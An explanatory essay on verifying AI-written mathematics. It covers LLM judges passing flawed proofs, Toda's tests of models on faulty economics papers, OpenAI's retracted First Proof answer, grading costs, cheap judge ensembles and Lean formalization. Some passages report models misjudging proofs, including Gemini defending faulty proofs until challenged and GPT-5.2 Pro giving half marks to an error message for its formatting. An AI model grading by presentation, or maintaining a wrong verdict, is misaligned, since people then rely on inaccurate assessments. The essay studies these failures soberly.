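One part of algorithms problem 9 asks about a walker on a grid who follows a fixed list of instructions, such as "take exit 2, then exit 1". The exits at each junction are numbered, and the list must take the walker to every junction however the exits are numbered. According to the o3 proof, at least half of all lists work for any given numbering, so some list must work for every numbering.

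To see the mistake, suppose there are only two lists and two numberings, and each list works for a different numbering. Half the lists work for each numbering, but neither list works for both. A valid argument has to show that failures are much rarer. If the shares of lists that fail for each numbering add up to less than 1 across all the numberings, at least one list works for every numbering.

The other five judges all gave this proof 0.5, and four of them identified the mistake. Llama and Qwen praised the proof's structure, but nobody tested them on a plainer version of the same argument, so the structure may not be why they gave it that mark.

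### Faulty proofs in economics journals

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, the economist Alexis Akira Toda (2026) asked AI models about four published papers whose errors Toda had helped to find or correct. The models gave verdicts instead of marks. Three of the papers, by Tirole (1985), Kocherlakota (1992), and Stachurski and Toda (2019), contain a faulty proof. The table shows each model's first verdict, before Toda challenged it.

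| Faulty proof | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, Proposition 1(c) | Correct | Correct | Correct result and core logic, but not fully rigorous |
| Kocherlakota, Proposition 4 | Correct | Essentially correct, with one step not fully justified | Error found |
| Stachurski and Toda, Proposition 5 | Correct | Correct | Gaps found |

Toda used Gemini 3.5 Flash for the first two papers and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for the third. The fourth paper involved a dispute over whether its model contains a "bubble" in the usual sense. Gemini wrongly answered yes, and the other two LLMs correctly answered no.

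Kocherlakota's error is the easiest to check. It is the claim that a sequence a_t that does not converge must keep making upward jumps larger than some fixed size. The sequence a_t = sin(√t) is a counterexample. It is close to −1 at t = 22, to 1 at t = 62 and to −1 again at t = 121, and it keeps oscillating forever. But √t grows ever more slowly, so the steps shrink towards zero. Around t = 10,000, neighboring terms differ by at most about 0.005.

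Gemini's first answer was that the proof was sound, and it defended this part of the proof when Toda questioned it. It changed its answer only after Toda suggested that the steps might shrink to zero. It then produced the counterexample sin(√t) itself, which it had not done when first checking the proof. ChatGPT found the error at the first prompt, gave a similar counterexample, sin(log(t + 1)), and proved the proposition correctly. Toda considers ChatGPT's proof more elegant than the published correction, which Toda co-wrote.

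Tirole's error was harder for the models to find. Tirole concludes from a quantity f_t shrinking to zero that the interest rate must settle at its level in a simpler economy without dividends. Toda points out that the interest rate could instead grow without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to zero. When Toda asked ChatGPT why the rate had to settle, it identified the case that Tirole had not justified, and after several more prompts built a complete counterexample. Claude offered a numerical counterexample that violated one of the proposition's assumptions. Gemini kept defending the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction.

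Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This is true for Tirole's paper, but ChatGPT found the errors in the other two faulty proofs when Toda told it only which proposition to check. It may have seen those corrections in training, since they came out in 2020 and 2023. Toda turned off web search and memory when testing ChatGPT on Tirole's paper. A draft of the correction to Tirole's paper had been online since July 2025, but ChatGPT initially approved the proof and gave a different counterexample from the draft's, which suggests that it was not recalling the draft. Toda did not include any sound proofs, so a model that found fault with every proof would have looked perfect.

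Human referees had approved all of these papers. Tirole's has more than 2,000 citations, and its error went uncorrected for about 40 years. Ten reviewers and advisers at four journals assessed Stachurski and Toda's paper, and according to Toda, none of them seemed to have read the proof. If so, they missed the error because they did not check the proof, and how well it was written made no difference.

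### A verdict that OpenAI reversed

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) presented ten research questions whose solutions had been kept off the internet. OpenAI tried all ten using an internal model and some feedback from human experts, and posted the results on February 14. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct, according to *Scientific American*.

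Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five answers as likely correct. OpenAI had at first believed that its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but it changed its mind after the organizers published their commentary and other mathematicians analyzed the proof. Both judgments were OpenAI's own, because the organizers did not grade solutions in this first round (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

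OpenAI did not describe the error. The organizers explained how ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had failed on the same problem in their own trials, though OpenAI's internal model may or may not have failed in the same way. The problem asks whether a single function W works for every member of an infinite family. Some of ChatGPT's attempts chose a different W for each member, which makes the problem much easier. The proof about the walker's instructions contains the same kind of mistake, going from "something works for each" to "one thing works for all".

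ChatGPT's best attempt found a suitable W and then had to show that a certain integral is not zero. It tried to make the function inside the integral constant wherever it is not zero, which would have settled the matter, but this is impossible. In the simplest case the integral is a Gauss sum, and a small example shows the difficulty. If ω = e^(2πi/5), then

ω − ω² − ω³ + ω⁴ = √5.

The sum is nonzero, but the argument doesn't prove this because it treats the four terms as equal when they are different complex numbers. ChatGPT had taken the impossible condition from what it called a "standard" existence result. A reader who accepts familiar facts without checking them, as mathematicians often do, could easily have missed the error in that line.

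A reader who knows that a proof must be wrong can still find it hard to locate the error. Abouzaid saw that two model-written solutions to problem 8, which is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, must each contain a gap. Finding the error in one of them took a careful reading. The error was an assertion that the edges and corners of the surface have neighborhoods that do not overlap. This is false because an edge runs up to its corners, so any neighborhood of the edge overlaps any neighborhood of the corner.

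### Top scores from human raters

No published audit seems to document a case in which human raters gave the highest correctness score to a wrong calculation, such as a power series with one bad coefficient. Such a case would be the closest human parallel to the LLM judges' mistakes. An obvious place to look is HelpSteer2, a public Nvidia dataset in which people rated model replies for correctness and other qualities. Its raters' agreement on correctness was 0.793, where 1 is perfect agreement. As with the Open Proof Corpus, high agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, so finding such a case would require recomputing the answers.

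One of Gonzalez and colleagues' experts came close to giving a wrong answer top marks, knowingly awarding credit for something other than a correct argument. Discrete mathematics problem 27 asks for a symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons. The expert wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution was wrong and that a published result seemed to rule out its construction, but still gave it 0.75. Another solution received 0.5 for finding the right reference and summarizing it plausibly, although the expert did not think it should count as a proof. The expert explained that the problem was at research level. Neither solution passed.

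### Half marks for an error message

The most direct sign of credit for presentation comes from answers with no mathematics. GPT-5 Pro sometimes failed to return a solution, and the judges then received only the problem statement and an error message. For algorithms problem 9, GPT-5.2 Pro gave such a page 0.5 in one grading and 0.25 in the other. Its only stated reason for the 0.5 was "including the correct problem context and formatting". The other six judges gave the page 0.0, including Llama, which had passed o3's faulty proof of the same problem.

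GPT-5.2 Pro chose the mark before it wrote this explanation, so formatting may not have been the real reason. The page was also far from passing, and credit for an empty answer does not show that good formatting hides errors in a full answer.

Gonzalez and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate failures, and Toda chose papers already known to be wrong, so neither set can show how often graders fail. A striking mistake can also mislead readers about which judge to avoid. GPT-5.2 Pro gave half marks to an error message, yet its scores across all the university proofs were the closest to the experts'.

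## What it costs to verify an answer

The work needed to verify an answer depends on what the answer claims. A counterexample is usually quick to check once someone has found it. The triangle that disproved the claim about spanning trees takes a minute to check, although finding it took more work. Showing that a true statement has no counterexample requires a proof.

If an answer states that the equation 2^n = n² has exactly two solutions in positive integers, n = 2 and n = 4, a reader can confirm both by substitution, since 2² = 2² and 2⁴ = 4² = 16. Similarly, a reader can check an antiderivative by differentiating it, or a factorization by multiplying it out. Evaluating a formula numerically, as with the series for e^x cos x, takes almost as little work. But substitution doesn't show that the list of solutions is complete, so an answer that gave only n = 2 would pass the same test.

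To rule out other solutions, the answer might prove by induction that 2^n is larger than n² from n = 5 onwards. This is true at n = 5, where 32 > 25. If it is true for some n, doubling both sides gives 2^(n+1) > 2n². The proof then needs 2n² to be larger than (n + 1)², which follows from

2n² − (n + 1)² = n² − 2n − 1,

because the right-hand side is positive when n is at least 3. A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly, can confirm this identity at once. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, describes using such programs to settle a complicated manipulation once and for all, instead of rereading it again and again.

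The program checks only the formula that someone types in. It would not reveal that the proof had skipped n = 1 and n = 3, which the induction doesn't cover. (Neither is a solution, since 2 ≠ 1 and 8 ≠ 9.) To find that gap, someone has to read the argument or translate it into a formal language that a computer can check. Both take more work than the other checks, so it makes sense to do them last.

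### Forty-five minutes a proof

In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading just over 1,300 university proofs, or about 45 minutes a proof. This time was usually split between two experts, so one grader may have spent little more than 20 minutes on each proof. In that time the grader chose a score, wrote a justification and marked where the errors were.

Judging every step separately takes longer. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators label all 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad problems. This took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. The total covers the first annotation and three rounds of review, so if all four passes took equally long, each took just under 40 minutes per solution.

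The 13 graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, an average of about 390 each. The paper does not report hours, but at 20 minutes a proof, each grader would have spent about 32 hours a week grading. The work was kept manageable because graders gave only a pass or fail with a short justification, and most proofs had a single grader.

Easier problems cost less to check. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) paid 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers about $50,000 for two months' work on *MathDebugger*. This produced 4,000 labeled questions, half of them deliberately faulty, and 2,000 labeled answers, at about $8 an item. The annotators solved each problem before judging it, and two reviewers checked every label. The researchers discarded some of the material along the way, so the cost per item examined was lower than $8.

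All four projects collected unusually careful labels, so what they spent is a poor guide to what a teacher spends on a quiz. It does show why developers use LLM judges for training. At 45 minutes each, checking a million answers by hand would take 750,000 hours, or about 375 years of full-time work for one person.

### Judges for a sixth of a cent

Grayzel tested whether the cheapest LLM judges are good enough to replace expensive ones, using 200 model-written olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Each judge received a reference solution but no marking scheme for the problem. A judge agreed with the human grader if both passed the proof or both failed it.

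| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5% | $0.0036 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

The two best cheap judges matched the expensive ones at 1% to 10% of the cost, but the test doesn't show that they are better. GPT-OSS-120B's lead over Claude has a 90% interval from −2 to +6 percentage points, and it averaged 85.1% over four runs, slightly below Claude's single result. The interval does make it unlikely that GPT-OSS-120B is much worse than Claude.

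A reference solution probably helps cheap judges most. Without one, the cheap judges in Naik and colleagues' tests trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy. Grayzel suggests that a judge has less work to do when it has a reference. Cheap judges also differ in accuracy. On whole solutions in Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 83.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, fairly close to GPT-5's 89.7%, but only 57.0% for Llama 3.3 70B.

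Paying for more computation does not always help. When Grayzel raised Gemini's reasoning effort, its cost quadrupled but its agreement with humans stayed at 84.0%. On a separate sample, however, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest.

Grayzel's voting rules, described earlier, combined the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma on all 1,000 proofs in the collection. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

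| Rule for passing a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of passed proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B passes it | 18% | 11% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes it | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| At least two of the three judges pass it | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| All three judges pass it | 7% | 22% | 15% |

Requiring all three judges to agree, instead of taking a majority vote, cut the number of wrong proofs accepted from 107 to 45 but raised the number of correct proofs rejected from 30 to 76. Either rule costs less than one cent a proof, so the main drawback of the stricter rule is that it rejects more correct proofs. This drawback was larger on ProofBench, where unanimity rejected 41.5% of correct proofs and a majority vote rejected 18.1%. The ranking of the three individual judges also reversed there, which is a reason not to rely on whichever judge did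 best in a single test.

Of the 45 wrong proofs that passed all three judges, humans had given 32 a mark of 4 or 5 out of 7, just below the pass mark of 6. The judges could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that detected a gap in a good proof had to either pass it or give it a 0 or 1.

### When a further check is worth paying for

Someone who has a passed answer can use it as it is or pay for another check. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, and L the loss if the error goes undetected. Using the answer unchecked costs pL on average. A check that costs c and catches a share q of errors leaves an average loss of p(1 − q)L, for a total of c + p(1 − q)L. The check is worthwhile when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to

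c < p · q · L.

For example, one-sixth of the university proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed were wrong, so p = 1/6. A 45-minute reading costs about $50 at an assumed wage of $65 an hour. If the reader catches every error (q = 1), the check is worth its cost when L is more than $300. If the reader catches only 90% of errors, the threshold rises to about $333. L would be below both thresholds for a student's practice exercise and usually far above them for a formula in an engineering design.

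The value of q has to refer to errors that the first grader missed, because a second LLM judge may catch 60% of all wrong proofs but a much smaller share of those the first judge missed.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can cost more than the judge. Suppose a second judge costs $0.16 per answer, catches half of the remaining errors and objects to a fifth of the correct answers. A person then reviews each objection for $50 and always gets it right. With p = 1/6, the judge objects to a quarter of all answers, so the average cost per answer is $0.16 for the judge plus $12.50 for the person, or $12.66.

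Under these assumptions, the best choice depends on L as follows:

- Below about $152, use the answer without another check.
- Between about $152 and $448, use the second judge and have a person review its objections.
- Above about $448, have a person read every answer.

The first boundary is where the savings from the second judge, L/12, equal $12.66. The second is where the average cost of the errors it misses, also L/12, equals the extra $37.34 for reading everything. Different error rates would move both boundaries, but a cheap judge is generally most useful for intermediate stakes.

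### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof can remove uncertainty about individual steps. Its writer states the theorem and the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in that language is true.

The formal theorem may still not be the one somebody wanted. A problem might be to find all positive integers n that satisfy 2^n = n². Someone could formalize it as "there is a set S that equals the set of all solutions". Lean would accept a one-line proof that lets S be the set of all solutions, even though it doesn't mention the actual solutions, 2 and 4. Kontorovich uses this kind of example to explain why AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, had to guess a specific answer before it could start on a formal proof.

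*Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes the formalization of seven research papers, points out that no program can certify that a formal statement matches the informal one. A person has to compare the two, or trust a language model to do it. The comparison has to cover the definitions as well as the theorem, because a wrong definition can make a hard statement trivial.

OpenAI's ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, published on August 1, 2026, show how much work remains for people after a formal check. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the main results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the individual chapters. It distinguishes the statement proved in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript,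 and the achievement that OpenAI advertised, and the Lean proof settles only the first of these.

The assessments contain no confirmed error in a main result, but two chapters show that verifying a formal proof is different from verifying a readable one. One of the two assessments of chapter 8, on an inequality for the volume of certain convex bodies, recommended major revision. The reviewer had no counterexample but found parts of the written argument too compressed to check independently. The main result also has a complete Lean proof, so a gap in the manuscript would not make the formal theorem false, but readers could not learn from the manuscript why the theorem is true.

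An early audit of chapter 6 mistakenly reported that a condition in the proof used the wrong probability. The manuscript had a bar over a symbol to mark it as the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Checking a criticism against the original document takes little effort, and here it would have prevented a false alarm.

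Other questions were about originality, which no proof checker can judge. In the three assessments of chapter 5, on the permanent (a relative of the determinant), the assessors accepted the proofs but asked OpenAI to separate its new constructions from existing tools.

The audit is weaker evidence than 18 independent verifications would be. Some reviewers checked constants and lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure or the exposition, and one person could write several assessments. The two auditors took part in the reviews they summarize, and they used AI to help write the audit. Their conclusion is about how well people have checked the manuscripts, and it doesn't weaken the Lean proofs.

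### A hundred papers a day

Kontorovich argues that without formal proofs, even very accurate AI would give mathematicians too much to read. If a system wrote 100 papers a day and 99 were correct, someone who wanted to rely on them would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and could still miss the error. The signs that help experts decide which human authors to trust would help little here, because they would hardly differ among papers from one system.

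Kontorovich concludes that raising accuracy to 99.999% would not solve the problem, because readers still could not tell which papers were wrong. A system that produced only 10 papers a year, each with a formal proof and a statement that mathematicians could read, would be more useful.

The argument is convincing for anyone who builds on many results if each paper has a 99% chance of being correct. If a theorem depends on 50 such papers and their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.999% per paper, that chance rises to 99.95%, and most mathematicians would probably accept the remaining 0.05% risk. The rule for checking leads to the same conclusion, since fewer checks are worthwhile when p is smaller. Readers also need to check only the papers they use, not all 100.

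Human refereeing doesn't provide certainty either. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky's remark that people hardly ever check a hard technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct. A fluent model can write arguments that resemble correct ones, and people might soon trust a model that has been right 99% of the time.

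Formal checking was not a practical solution when Kontorovich wrote in September 2025. Lean's main library lacked the definitions needed even to state most theorems in Kontorovich's field, analytic number theory, and it was growing more slowly than mathematics. Kontorovich hoped AI would speed up the translation of mathematics into Lean.

In work published in March 2026, Gloeckle and colleagues used thousands of Claude agents to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in one week. The agents formalized all 340 target theorems and definitions, including the proofs, for about $100,000, or roughly $200 a page and $300 a target. The researchers estimated that human experts would have cost at least as much.

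At $200 a page, formalizing 100 papers a day, each 30 pages long, would cost $600,000 a day, or $6,000 a paper. That is a lot for a paper that few people will read, but modest for one that others will build on. The comparison with human reading is closer for a single proof. Suppose a $50 reading has already caught 90% of the errors in the earlier example. About one in 51 of the remaining answers would then be wrong, so a $300 formalization would be worth buying only if an undetected error cost more than about $15,000.

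Research papers may cost more to formalize than the textbook did. The researchers chose a book with complete proofs and few outside dependencies, and the background it needed was already in Lean's library. A paper that relies on unformalized work needs that work formalized first. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports $20,206 in model charges between February and June 2026 for building a library in one area of mathematical physics. Later papers can reuse such a library.

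In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents translated a logic textbook into Lean, but experts still spent about six person-months (roughly 1,000 hours) on the project. They tracked more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent about the same amount of time on more than 1,300 proofs.

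Much of that work went into matching the formal text to the book's meaning, which a proof checker cannot do. In the combinatorics project, LLM reviewers compared the formal statements with the book's. One of the problems the agents found and fixed was a placeholder used in place of a real definition. A similar mistake could remain if an LLM reviewer approved it, so the weaknesses of LLM judges matter here too, although the judges have far less text to misjudge.

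Cheaper formalization therefore resolves most of Kontorovich's objection. OpenAI released ten formally proved results in one day, as many as Kontorovich's preferred system would produce in a year. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, people would still have to review a few dozen lines of definitions and theorem statements for each publication. For 100 papers a day, that is several thousand lines, which is too many for one mathematician to read carefully, but the people who want to use the results could easily divide the reading among themselves.
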